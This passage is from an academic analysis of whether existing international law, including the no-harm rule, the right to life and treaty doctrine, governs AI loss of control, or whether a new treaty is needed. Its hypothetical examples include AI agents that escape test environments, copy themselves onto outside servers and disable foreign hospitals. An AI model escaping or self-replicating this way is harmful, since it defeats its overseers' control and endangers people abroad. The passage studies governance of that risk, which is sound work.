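Critics of precaution object to its costs as well as its legal status. The legal scholar McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk, so regulation aimed at that risk should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that even Sunstein, an influential critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They also distinguish cost-effectiveness, choosing the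 cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, from weighing safety against economic benefits.

This answer works better for testing and supervision than for a long ban on development. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance by controlling outbreaks of disease. A court considering a ban might therefore have to weigh the lives it might protect against the lives AI might save. McGinnis's advice to wait, however, assumes that we will know more before any irreversible harm occurs, which nobody can guarantee.

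### How certain the threat must be

Older human rights cases set a threshold that would be hard to meet for the risk of human extinction by AI. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned protecting particular people from criminal violence, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. A year earlier, the court had rejected a complaint by people living near a Swiss power station because they had not shown that renewing its licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

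Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since changed. The European Court has applied the positive duty to dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes, without requiring proof that disaster is imminent. The Human Rights Committee's guidance on the right to life, General Comment 36, refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and says that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, its lead author, explained that states must deal with the causes of a threat because they cannot wait until the last minute to intervene. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away.

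These authorities show that a threat need not be imminent, but they give less support to a duty to address a threat whose existence is disputed. Engineers understand, for example, how a reservoir can flood the homes below it, even if they cannot say when it will. The Committee's standard still requires reasonable foreseeability, and its explicit endorsement of precaution concerns the environment and unsustainable development. The Committee did not find a violation of the right to life in the Billy case, partly because Australia still had time to act. The European Court expressly relied on precaution in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), but that case was about the right to private and family life.

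Druzin and colleagues reply with the principle of effectiveness, under which courts should interpret a right so that it gives practical protection. A right to life that applied only once extinction was imminent would protect nobody from it. This is a strong reason to require some action under uncertainty, but it sets no threshold for how plausible a threat must be before a state has to respond. Without one, a government would owe a duty to regulate against every disaster that anyone could describe. The article relies heavily on warnings from AI researchers, and the number who take the risk seriously is reasonable evidence that AI passes such a threshold.

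### People in other countries

A company's AI system may kill people far from the company's home state. The Covenant obliges each state to secure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which seems at first to exclude foreign victims. Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity causing it originated in their territory or was under their effective control. Druzin and colleagues say this "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including one from AI.

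It is disputed whether a state's duty to protect life extends to people in other countries. The Human Rights Committee considers that it does when a company's activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on life abroad. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), it rejected claims by six young people in Portugal against 32 other states over climate change, because the claimants were not within those states' jurisdiction. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply outside its territory. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change helps the argument somewhat. Monash University's *The International Court of Justice (ICJ) Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* reports that the court unanimously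 found that states have human rights obligations concerning the effects of climate change, but this finding does not settle who can bring a claim against which state.

The territorial limit matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. A state owes the duty to its own residents, and a permanent, worldwide loss of control would threaten them too. A state that regulated its AI companies well enough to protect its own residents from extinction would also protect foreigners. The right to life is harder to apply if an escaped agent shuts down hospitals in one foreign country and does no damage at home. The no-harm rule offers a more secure basis for a duty in that case.

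### Interpretation and consent

States make treaties by consent, and interpretation that goes too far imposes duties they never accepted. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties amend a treaty by agreement. The judges in the river case justified evolutionary interpretation as a way of respecting the parties' intentions.

A government that promised to protect life probably accepted that new dangers would appear, but it is much less plausible that in 1966 it agreed to require licences for training AI models. The nuclear weapons opinion suggests testing such a claim by looking at how states themselves have understood the treaty. If governments began to justify AI safety laws as a requirement of the right to life, that would be good evidence for the broad interpretation, whereas if they treated such laws as a policy choice, the interpretation would look more like an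 amendment to the treaty.

Druzin and colleagues' partial answer is that states have a "margin of appreciation", some freedom to choose how they protect life. An international body could then require a government to assess the risk and adopt a serious regulatory framework without prescribing a licensing system or a moratorium. The river judgment also gives them some support. The International Court of Justice refused to read Costa Rica's rights narrowly merely because they limited Nicaragua's sovereignty. It also accepted that Nicaragua could regulate the river to protect the environment, an aim the parties could not have anticipated in 1858.

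However, the more freedom states have, the less the duty requires of them. The principle of effectiveness supports a more demanding duty, but it sets no clear limit, because almost any additional safety measure would make the right to life more effective. A sensible limit is to treat risk assessment and some real supervision of dangerous development as existing obligations, and to leave more specific controls for states to agree on.

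Consent is a particular problem for states outside the relevant treaties, such as China, which has signed but not ratified the Covenant. The article responds that the right to life is also customary law, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* recognizes that a treaty rule can bind outsiders once it has become custom. But states' general acceptance of the right does not show that they accept every positive duty that courts and expert bodies have drawn from it. Each of those duties would need its own support in state practice and *opinio juris*.

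### A duty without adequate regulation

Druzin and colleagues find an existing obligation, but they also say that no legal framework currently exists for dealing with the threat. They note that President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, that California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm, and that the European Union's AI Act does not directly confront extinction. European regulation has improved somewhat, since the code of practice for general-purpose models now refers to loss of control.

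Both camps can cite the article. Supporters of the sufficiency view can say that the law is in place and governments are breaking it, so they need to comply. Supporters of the gap view can reply that a duty so many governments have failed to notice is not guiding anybody, and that a treaty could supply the missing regulation. Druzin and colleagues do not have to choose between these responses, because they also interpret precaution as requiring states to cooperate on preventive measures, which states could do by negotiating a treaty.

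## The case against creating a new legal category, and the replies

Opponents of a new legal category, meaning a separate set of rules with its own definition of loss of control, argue that it could leave states less protected than they are now. They fear that it would split the law, displace stricter duties, fix a definition too early or weaken existing standards. They are replying to the suggestion that a treaty on loss of control might be harmless even if existing law is adequate, since a government can owe the same duty twice.

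### Fragmentation

Over the past half-century or so, international law has grown mostly through treaties on particular subjects, which different groups of governments negotiated with little coordination. In 2002 the International Law Commission set up a study group on the resulting fragmentation. The group's chairman, Martti Koskenniemi, wrote a 250-page study, and the group adopted 42 short conclusions. The full Commission took note of the conclusions and commended them, according to IELP Blog's *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006). They are therefore expert guidance and do not bind states.

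The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) describes how fields such as trade law and environmental law have developed their own principles, institutions and expertise. States often create a special regime because they want to depart from the general law. Under *lex specialis*, the more specific rule usually prevails. For example, human rights law prohibits arbitrary killing in war as well as in peace, but the International Court of Justice held in its nuclear weapons opinion that the law of armed conflict determines which wartime killings are arbitrary. A soldier may therefore lawfully kill an enemy fighter when a police officer could not kill a suspect in the same circumstances.

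A special regime can also replace the usual remedies. After Iran held American diplomats hostage in Tehran, the International Court of Justice described diplomatic law as a "self-contained regime" that specifies what the host country may do if diplomats abuse their privileges. An AI treaty with its own procedure for breaches might similarly prevent an injured state from using the remedies it has now.

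The duties themselves could conflict. Suppose an AI treaty obliges each party to admit any model that another party has certified as safe, and a government then learns that one certified model tends to copy itself onto outside servers. The no-harm rule might require the government to keep the model out of its data centres, but the treaty would require it to admit the model. A committee set up under the treaty would probably favour admission, because the Commission concluded that a special regime's rules should be interpreted in line with the regime's purpose. A court hearing a neighbouring country's complaint might well favour exclusion.

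The International Law Commission itself thought such problems manageable. Its main technique is harmonisation, which means interpreting rules on the same issue as compatible wherever possible. The committee could, for instance, interpret the duty to admit certified models as lasting only while the certificate remains accurate. General law also stays in force and governs whatever the special rule leaves out. If the special regime fails, for example because essential parties withdraw, general law applies again in full. This would matter if the country with the leading developers left an AI treaty. The Commission adds that general law may prevail where the special rule would frustrate the general law's purpose or harm third parties.

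These techniques do not settle which institution has authority when several claim it. The Commission deliberately left that question aside, so the committee and the court in the example could each apply harmonisation and still disagree.

International law would still be fragmented without an AI treaty. Villalobos and Maas point out that several institutions already have overlapping roles in AI, and they regard this growing fragmentation as an obstacle to cooperation. A single treaty might reduce it. The objection that new treaties fragment the law is stronger against a series of small, uncoordinated AI treaties.

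### The climate precedent on displacement

A related fear is that a weak AI treaty would displace stronger general duties. Suppose the treaty required states only to publish an annual report on AI safety. A government that published its report but did nothing to supervise its AI companies might argue that the treaty was *lex specialis* and that the law required nothing more. Some governments made a similar argument about climate change, and the International Court of Justice rejected it in 2025.

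During negotiations on the first climate convention in June 1991, Vanuatu submitted a proposal on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, as Nauru (2024) explained to the Court. It included a savings clause, a provision that preserves existing law. Under this clause, the convention would be "without prejudice to the existing rights under international law", including the rules on liability for damage to people, property and the environment. A draft that August still had a shorter clause on liability, but the final text of 1992 had neither.

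Some of the island states then tried to protect their rights on their own. When Nauru signed the convention on 8 June 1992, it declared that signing would "in no way constitute a renunciation of any rights" concerning state responsibility for the effects of climate change, and that the convention could not be interpreted as "derogating from the principles of general international law". WIPO's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* reproduces the declaration. Fiji, Kiribati, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu made similar ones. Nine countries, including Nauru, the Marshall Islands and the Philippines, did so when they joined the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. According to Nauru, no other party ever objected.

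The declarations became important when the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states on climate change. Some governments replied that the climate treaties were careful compromises and displaced any other rules on the subject. The legal website Verfassungsblog names the United States among them, and IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) attributes the argument to some high-emitting countries. The argument would have helped such countries considerably, because the Paris Agreement lets each government set its own contribution to cutting emissions, whereas the customary duty of prevention applies whatever a government has promised.

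Nauru (2024) argued in written comments that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or the parties clearly intended to exclude the general rule. The Court applied essentially this test in July 2025, taking it from the International Law Commission. In the opinion published by the United Nations, the judges found neither an inconsistency nor such an intention. The preambles of the climate treaties refer to other rules of international law. The judges also thought that careful negotiation of the treaties did not in itself show an intention to exclude those rules, because the governments knew about them and could have excluded them expressly.

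McMenamin (2025), in *The ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion and Systemic Integration*, suggests that the Court might have given a much narrower answer if it had not considered the whole of international law. This approach allowed it to conclude that a state's responsibility can extend to the production of fossil fuels as well as their consumption.

The Court dealt separately with what happens after a breach. Some governments argued that the climate treaties had their own system for this, citing the Paris Agreement's "loss and damage" provision and its compliance committee. The judges replied that the provision concerns cooperation, not liability. The committee is "non-adversarial and non-punitive" and cannot settle disputes or provide remedies. The ordinary rules of state responsibility therefore still applied. The judges cited the declarations in support of this conclusion but did not mention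 them when deciding that the duty of prevention still applied, although Nauru had relied on them for both points.

This is a good precedent for supporters of an AI treaty. It suggests that a treaty does not displace general duties just because it is more specific, and that a mild compliance procedure does not remove the ordinary remedies. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the result depended on what the climate treaties contained. If governments stated in an AI treaty that it was the only source of their duties on loss of control, they would supply the intention that was missing in the climate case.

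A weak treaty could also lower standards without displacing any existing rules. The Court said that a state's full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties "suggests", but does not prove, that it substantially complies with its customary duties. A government under a weak AI treaty could therefore cite its published annual safety report as evidence of due diligence. That evidence would not be very persuasive, because the Court was referring to climate treaties that it had interpreted as fairly demanding. By the same reasoning, a demanding AI treaty might put pressure on countries that refused to join. The Court said that a state which stays outside the climate treaties, and does not cooperate in an equivalent way, has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties.

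### What a savings clause would do

An AI treaty's savings clause might provide that nothing in the treaty reduces a state's duties under general international law, or another state's right to bring a claim for breaches of them. Suppose the treaty's only substantive rule is that a government must warn other states within three days when an AI agent escapes from a test environment. A company tests an agent on a badly isolated network. The agent escapes and disables hospital computers in a neighbouring country, and the company's government warns other states the next day.

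Without a savings clause, that government might argue that because the parties discussed prevention but could agree only on warnings, they meant to leave prevention to each state's discretion. The 2025 opinion makes this argument weak, and a savings clause would make it almost hopeless. The neighbouring country could accept that the warning was prompt and still claim that the government had failed to supervise the test. The treaty could also state that complying with it does not by itself prove due diligence, which would limit the use of a weak treaty as evidence.

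A savings clause preserves existing duties but creates no new ones. If the no-harm rule does not cover damage done through software, the neighbouring country could rely only on the treaty's rule on warnings, which the other government had obeyed. People who think existing law is sufficient can therefore rely on such a clause with more confidence than people who think it has a gap.

A savings clause may also be hard to obtain, as the island states found. States can fall back on declarations, but these are weaker. Nauru accepted that its own declarations did not change anyone's obligations under the climate treaties. It argued only that they were evidence of how to interpret the treaties, particularly since nobody had objected, and that they helped to stop the treaties' weaker rules from becoming customary law.

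Nauru relied on the Court's 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases for the claim about custom. The judges said that a treaty rule could quickly become custom only if the supporting practice included that of states "whose interests are specially affected". Nauru argued that small states suffering from climate change were specially affected. It is less clear which states AI specially affects. Countries that host the leading developers could claim that status because AI rules would mostly constrain them. Countries that depend on foreign AI systems could also claim it because they would have little control over an accident. A worldwide loss of control would affect everyone, so no group of states would be specially affected.

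Displacement is a good reason to insist on a savings clause, but by itself a poor reason to refuse to negotiate.

### Defining the harm too early

Critics of a treaty worry about premature codification, in which negotiators choose a definition that later fits the harm badly. Codification is easiest when states have already worked out a rule in practice and need only write it down, but experts do not yet agree on whether a coding assistant that wipes a database counts as loss of control.

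The definition could easily be too narrow. A treaty that applied only when people were unable to regain control might not cover an agent that disrupted a port for a week, unnoticed by the engineers who could have stopped it. Choosing what to regulate is just as difficult. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) considers a treaty modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which would restrict particular uses of AI. Such a treaty would be simple and would help against deliberate misuse, but it would not address an unexpected loss of control during a permitted use. States could instead regulate the development of AI systems, but they would then probably need a threshold, based on a system's size or expected abilities, and a way to update it as the technology changed.

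Negotiations on this scale are slow. Baker notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and an agreed statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency. If talks on AI began in 2027 and took as long, the treaty would be ready in about 2037, and its definitions might be years old by then. Unlike critics of a treaty, Baker concludes that lawyers should start working on the design now, because states will probably not have ten years.

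An unsuccessful treaty might also weaken customary law. Suppose governments draft a treaty requiring a licence for the most dangerous AI development, and only 20 states join. Before the treaty, a lawyer could argue that due diligence already required some form of licensing. Afterwards, other governments could reply that the treaty would have been unnecessary if the duty already existed, and that most states had declined to accept it.

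Writing the rules down without making them a treaty might work better. In 2001, the year it completed its articles on preventing cross-border harm, the International Law Commission also finished articles on state responsibility, after more than four decades of work. The General Assembly took note of the state responsibility articles, and states have not turned them into a treaty. A treaty conference could have reopened the Commission's compromises, and a treaty with few parties might have cast doubt on rules that courts were already applying to every state. The articles have still been influential. In its 2025 opinion, the Court described them as reflecting custom in many respects and used them to explain the consequences of breaching climate obligations.

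This precedent is of limited help for AI, because the articles on responsibility organised a large body of earlier decisions and state practice, and nothing comparable exists on the supervision of AI developers. The Commission's articles on preventing harm have also not become a treaty, and 25 years later it is still doubtful whether custom requires states to license hazardous activities. A non-treaty text can work well for general principles that courts use regularly, but detailed safety requirements probably need something closer to express agreement.

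States have also made a treaty before they fully understood the danger. They adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Scientists had suspected for years that industrial chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, but were still unsure how severe the damage would be. The convention allowed for this uncertainty by covering activities that "modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer". It required states to cooperate and to take appropriate legislative or administrative measures, within their means. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and obliges its parties to phase out the main ozone-depleting substances on a fixed schedule. States were still amending it in 2016.

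An AI treaty could follow the same sequence, beginning with a general duty concerning systems that escape human control or are likely to do so, and leaving thresholds and testing requirements to a later protocol. The parties could then correct a mistaken threshold without renegotiating the whole treaty.

The comparison with the ozone treaties makes AI look somewhat easier to regulate than it is. Scientists could measure ozone, and governments could list the chemicals they wanted to eliminate. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how likely a model is to escape control, and the danger may depend as much on how people connect and deploy models as on the models themselves. The general duty in the 1985 Vienna Convention would also have achieved much less without the specific duties in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Still, the ozone treaties are good evidence that states can start with a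 general duty despite scientific uncertainty, provided that they can agree on specific rules later.

### Dilution through bargaining and vocabulary

Treaty negotiators often seek consensus, which gives the least willing governments considerable influence over the wording. This could cause the weakening that Just Security's essay on AI governance describes. A duty to take "all appropriate measures" against cross-border harm might become a duty to make reasonable efforts consistent with national economic priorities. A savings clause would preserve the older duty, but governments could still cite the newer wording as evidence of what states really accept.

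A change in vocabulary can also weaken standards. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, examines this problem for a commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government. For example, several governments have used the phrase "bias mitigation" in policy documents on military AI. Kgomosotho argues that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, whereas mitigation implies only reducing it. Suppose an army's software wrongly identifies members of one ethnic group as threats twice as often as other people. If the army halved the difference, it could fairly say that it had mitigated the bias, but it would still be discriminating.

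Kgomosotho compares such terms with the vocabulary that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks, including "pre-emptive self-defence" and, for drone attacks, "signature strikes". Governments used these phrases to present new practices as consistent with existing law, and states remain deeply divided over them more than 20 years later.

The argument about "mitigation" is weaker when applied to loss of control. The prohibition of discrimination is absolute, but the duty to prevent cross-border harm is an obligation of conduct, and the International Law Commission's articles recognise that a state can sometimes only minimise a risk. A promise to mitigate the risk of loss of control would therefore weaken existing law less. Negotiators might do more damage by making "loss of control" the condition for duties that currently depend on harm. An AI agent could cause a serious accident abroad while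 its operators could still switch it off, and their government could then say that the AI treaty did not apply.

But avoiding a treaty would not keep such terms out of the law. "Bias mitigation" spread through policy documents and ethical principles, which governments write whether or not they are negotiating a treaty. Kgomosotho wants states to examine new terms more closely, and gives "meaningful human control" as a good example. The phrase began as a civil society idea and became central to UN discussions of autonomous weapons, where many states adopted it and others strongly disagreed. Treaty negotiations can provide this scrutiny, since government lawyers usually read a text more carefully when it will bind their state.

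Another way to avoid dilution is to begin with fewer countries. Baker thinks that a small group could agree much more easily than the whole world, but would lack legitimacy, because an AI accident could harm people in countries that had no say in the rules. The group could reduce this problem by letting others join and committing to a global agreement. In a 1990 agreement on chemical weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union pledged to work towards a worldwide ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which is open to all states, followed in 1993.

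### One broad treaty or several narrow ones

People who accept some of these objections but still want a treaty disagree about its scope. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general obligations and leaves states to make them specific through later protocols, as the ozone convention and the 1992 climate convention did. They acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they want theirs to include some specific obligations from the start.

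Taylor Dalton argues for narrow regimes in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026). Dalton doubts that states could or should establish international institutions to regulate something as widespread as AI, and proposes that they instead identify particular problems that require cooperation. The main example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons. A narrower subject gives governments less to bargain over, so they may reach a useful agreement sooner, and they can draw on methods that have worked for earlier technologies.

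A framework convention deals better with fragmentation, because later protocols would share its principles and institutions. It also lets states postpone the definitions they are least ready to write. But its breadth makes it easier to present as a complete code for AI, so it needs a savings clause more. It also gives reluctant governments more opportunities to weaken the text, and states may never adopt the protocols.

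Narrow regimes carry less risk of dilution, and a definition for one purpose is easier to write than one that must cover every kind of AI. But loss of control is not confined to one sector. A treaty on autonomous weapons might cover a military system that attacks the wrong target, but not a commercial agent that escapes from a company's servers. Separate treaties for weapons, finance and infrastructure could all fail to cover the developers of general-purpose models, and would make fragmentation worse.

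The two approaches are compatible if the first narrow agreement concerns loss of control directly. Baker suggests, among other things, a mandatory system of warnings when a model reaches an agreed level of ability or an AI security incident occurs. Instead of first agreeing on a general definition of loss of control, states could list the events that require a warning and revise the list as they learned from them. The warnings would also give states better evidence for drafting a framework convention. The warning system would remain in force even if negotiations on the convention failed.

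## The case that existing law leaves a gap

People who think existing law leaves a gap can still accept that some of its rules apply to AI. They may think that a rule is missing, that an existing rule lacks detail, or that there is no institution to apply it, and each gap calls for a different remedy.

### Rules, detail and institutions

A gap in rules exists when no duty covers a harmful event. States can close it only by accepting a new duty, through a treaty or through practice that becomes custom. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the law of war has such a gap, because international law governs human decisions and so does not cover what autonomous machines do. The essay's example is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, after AI had identified the targets. But the example is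 mostly about delegation, because the drones apparently did what people wanted. Their maker said that everything in the selected area would die. Somebody also chose the area and launched the drones, and existing law can apply to those decisions.

A gap in detail exists when a duty applies but a government cannot tell from it what to do. Courts, expert bodies and technical standards can often close this kind of gap without a new treaty. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, finds such gaps in how the law regulates the development and use of military AI and in who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) finds a similar problem with "meaningful human control". Scholars have explained the idea at length but have not produced a scored measure, with thresholds, that lawyers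 could use to compare systems or test one against a legal standard.

There is an institutional gap when nobody has the authority to inspect a project, receive warnings about it or order a halt. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) calls the challenge of governing AI "fundamentally institutional". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is about detecting loss of control from publicly available information, finds no single end-to-end system of oversight, only several partly overlapping instruments. It adds that voluntary self-governance by the leading companies is proving inadequate where it matters most.

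The arguments from the no-harm rule and the right to life count mainly against the claim that rules are missing. They count much less against the claim that institutions are missing, because a court cannot create a team of inspectors by interpreting an old duty broadly.

### What each body of law leaves out

The case for a gap in the rules is that each main body of international law depends on a condition that loss of control may not meet.

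Arms control law usually applies only where there is a weapon and someone who wants to have or use it. Sayapin (2026) argues in *International Law for a Fragile World* that states developed the Biological Weapons Convention to deal with deliberate misuse by states, and that it is poorly suited to a world of private laboratories and start-ups. This slightly understates the convention's scope, because it also obliges each party to stop anyone on its territory from making biological weapons. Still, a coding agent is not a weapon, and a company that loses control of one did not intend to attack anyone. Arms control law therefore leaves out nearly all cases in which companies lose control of AI. It would become relevant if an escaped system tried to produce a pathogen, or if an army lost control of a weapon that a treaty already restricts.

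Humanitarian law applies to armed conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* gives the usual definition, from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which requires armed force between states or protracted violence involving organised armed groups. An agent that escapes from a company's servers in peacetime meets neither condition, however much damage it does. The law covers far more in wartime, but Sayapin points out that it presumes a human can weigh the circumstances of an attack. When a system works faster than people can think, they supervise decisions they no longer really make. States must also review new weapons for compliance with the law, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

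Environmental law applies only to environmental damage. It would cover an AI system that released poison into a river while running a chemical works, but not one that deleted a hospital's records or emptied foreign bank accounts. The size of this gap depends on whether the no-harm rule extends to damage done through software.

Human rights law protects people, mainly those under the state's jurisdiction. It covers a domestic disaster that threatens lives, but its application to victims abroad is disputed. It also offers little to a foreign government if an AI agent wrecks that government's tax system without hurting anyone.

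A state is responsible under international law only for a wrongful act, but the law of state responsibility does not define which acts are wrongful. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, explains that the International Law Commission could finish its articles on state responsibility only by setting that question aside. The articles work reasonably well for AI that a government runs itself. A state is responsible for any entity exercising governmental authority, even one that exceeds its instructions, and Chesterman thinks this includes an AI system that goes beyond its intended limits. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that a state can also be responsible through the decision to authorise a system. The officials who make that decision are organs of the state, so nobody has to prove that the state controlled what the system did next.

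Harm from private AI is harder to cover, because a government that took due care has committed no wrongful act. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a well-regulated company through a flaw that nobody could have known about and does $2 billion of damage to a foreign port. The company's home state owes nothing, though the port may be able to sue the company. States have made no agreement about AI like the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which makes a state that launches a satellite "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the Earth's surface, however careful the state was.

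An important weakness of the argument by elimination is that the bodies of law it rules out are mostly specialised. In the Corfu Channel case, the obvious treaty on naval mines, from 1907, applied only in wartime, and the mines had exploded in peacetime. The International Court of Justice still found that Albania had a duty to warn of them. *The Issue of Lacunae in International Law and Non Liquet Revisited* (Morita, 2017) recounts that the Court relied on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity". General rules can therefore apply where specialised ones do not, so the argument succeeds in full only if the no-harm rule also fails to cover the risk. The port example supports the argument even so, because the injured state has no claim there although the no-harm rule applies.

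### Whether international law can have gaps at all

Some legal theorists would reject this argument because they think international law always has an answer. The best-known authority for their view is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. The Lotus, a French steamer, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted one of the French officers. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, agreed with Turkey, reasoning that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

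Lawyers usually summarise the judgment as "what is not prohibited is permitted". Quane (2014), in *Silence in International Law*, shows that this can mean two things. On the more common reading, which Quane finds in the work of the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky among others, international law itself grants the permission. On the other reading, the state is free only because no law applies. International law does not regulate pencil sharpening, for example, but it would be odd to say that it grants a right to sharpen pencils. Morita gives a practical reason for accepting some version of the principle. Without it, the first country to launch a satellite would have broken the law because no rule yet allowed satellites.

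Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading mid-twentieth-century international lawyer, thought the law complete for a different reason. He argued that a court may never declare *non liquet*, meaning that the law is too unclear or incomplete to decide a case, and that international tribunals had consistently refused to do so. If treaties and custom gave no answer, judges could turn to general principles of law. Julius Stone challenged this view in 1959. Morita quotes his remark that, given the pace of technological and political change, it would be "a miracle" if there had not been many cases that no clear rule could decide. But Stone also accepted that no tribunal had squarely declared a *non liquet* in more than 150 years of modern arbitration.

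In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said it could not conclude definitively whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Judge Higgins, dissenting, regarded this as in effect a *non liquet*, a court's refusal to decide because the law is silent or unclear. Judge Vereshchetin defended the Court, arguing that in an advisory opinion it should report a gap and leave lawmaking to others. Aznar-Gomez (1999), in *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law*, observes that the debate over *non liquet* might have seemed merely academic if the Court had not intervened.

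The *Lotus* principle that what is not prohibited is permitted fills a logical gap in the law on AI, but it does not control the danger. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States cut submarine telegraph cables at Manila that belonged to a British company. Britain admitted that no rule required compensation but asked the tribunal to supply one. The tribunal insisted that it could decide the case, reasoned from the law of naval warfare and found that nothing had prohibited the cutting. The company therefore bore the loss, even though the law had given a complete answer. Similarly, if no rule forbids training an AI system that might escape, a government may allow the training under the *Lotus* principle, but that does not make the system any less likely to escape.

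In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, apart from limits the state has accepted. A government could argue that the same principle applies to how powerful its AI systems may become. Under that argument, it would still owe other states whatever care the no-harm rule requires, but general international law would not limit the systems' abilities.

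Lauterpacht's version is more useful to the sufficiency view, because it encourages judges to look for a duty before they conclude that a state is free to act. A Tokyo court did this in 1963, in a case brought by survivors of the Hiroshima bombing against the Japanese government. The government argued that no law of war applied to a totally new kind of weapon, but the court extended existing principles by analogy and held that the bombing had been illegal. However, even if a complete legal system always gives judges an answer, they can't apply it until someone brings a case. The Tokyo ruling came 18 years after the bombing and awarded the survivors nothing.

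Calling the law's silence a "gap" is partly a moral judgment. Quane reports the legal theorist Jörg Kammerhofer's point that silence is a gap only if the law ought to have covered the matter. The reason for the silence may also matter. The French jurist Lucien Siorat distinguished gaps that states leave by accident from those they leave on purpose, and thought a court should decline to fill the deliberate ones. A 1949 treaty is silent about AI agents by accident, but it is harder to call the silence accidental when governments have discussed AI for years and mostly chosen non-binding principles. Quane adds that a court might treat silence differently when a new rule is about to emerge, and some would say one is now about to emerge for AI.

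### Actors and systems

Sayapin's main criticism is that international law focuses on what particular actors did, while technological risk comes from systems, by which Sayapin means the combined behaviour of software, data, infrastructure and institutions that no single party controls. Trading algorithms, for example, have caused financial markets to crash within minutes, although nobody intended harm or made a central decision.

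Suppose two companies in different countries each sell an AI agent that buys electricity, and each government tests its own company's agent and finds it safe. When both agents enter a third country's market, they react to each other's bids and drive the price so high that hospitals there cannot afford power. Testing either agent alone would not have revealed the problem, so it is hard to say which government failed to take care.

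Sayapin would therefore turn due diligence into a "continuous obligation of anticipatory risk management". States would have to maintain institutions able to find and reduce risks throughout a technology's life. They would also have to require risk assessments before companies deployed high-impact AI systems, and set enforceable standards of resilience for critical digital infrastructure. Sharing information and taking part in joint oversight would become separate legal duties. Some kinds of technological intervention would also be subject to collective limits that did not depend on each state's consent.

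A strict reading of the old duty would already cover much of this. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles call for risk assessment in advance and continuing attention afterwards, so Sayapin understates existing law by contrasting the new obligation with a duty to avoid harm "once it becomes visible". A lawyer could reasonably argue that a careful government would test how an agent behaves alongside other companies' agents, as well as on its own.

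Joint oversight is harder to derive from existing law. The 2001 articles provide for states to cooperate in preventing harm, but they create no body to supervise the electricity market in the example. No interpretation of due diligence could produce limits imposed without consent. Sayapin proposes reform, writing that due diligence "must be reformulated" and that states "should be required" to act. The proposals do not require a separate legal category for loss of control, but some require states to make new commitments.

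### Red lines and an international agency

Chesterman (2021) accepts that existing law applies. Even without a treaty, a state whose AI system threatens other countries must use due diligence to prevent the harm and must notify them if it occurs. Chesterman argues, however, that notification may not be enough to avert a catastrophe, and that international law's biggest problem is that it is hard to enforce. States could leave most AI to industry standards and national regulators, but a few activities would need prohibitions that apply everywhere.

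One of these "red lines" would forbid weapons that lack meaningful human control, along with AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. Another would require every AI system's conduct to be traceable to a person or company with a presence in at least one state, which Chesterman compares to the transponders that identify aircraft. A register of all AI systems would be unworkable because it might have to include every computer program, but developers could put a digital signature in the code and the law could forbid its removal. Traceability would also help states use existing law, since an injured state cannot invoke the no-harm rule without knowing where an AI agent came from.

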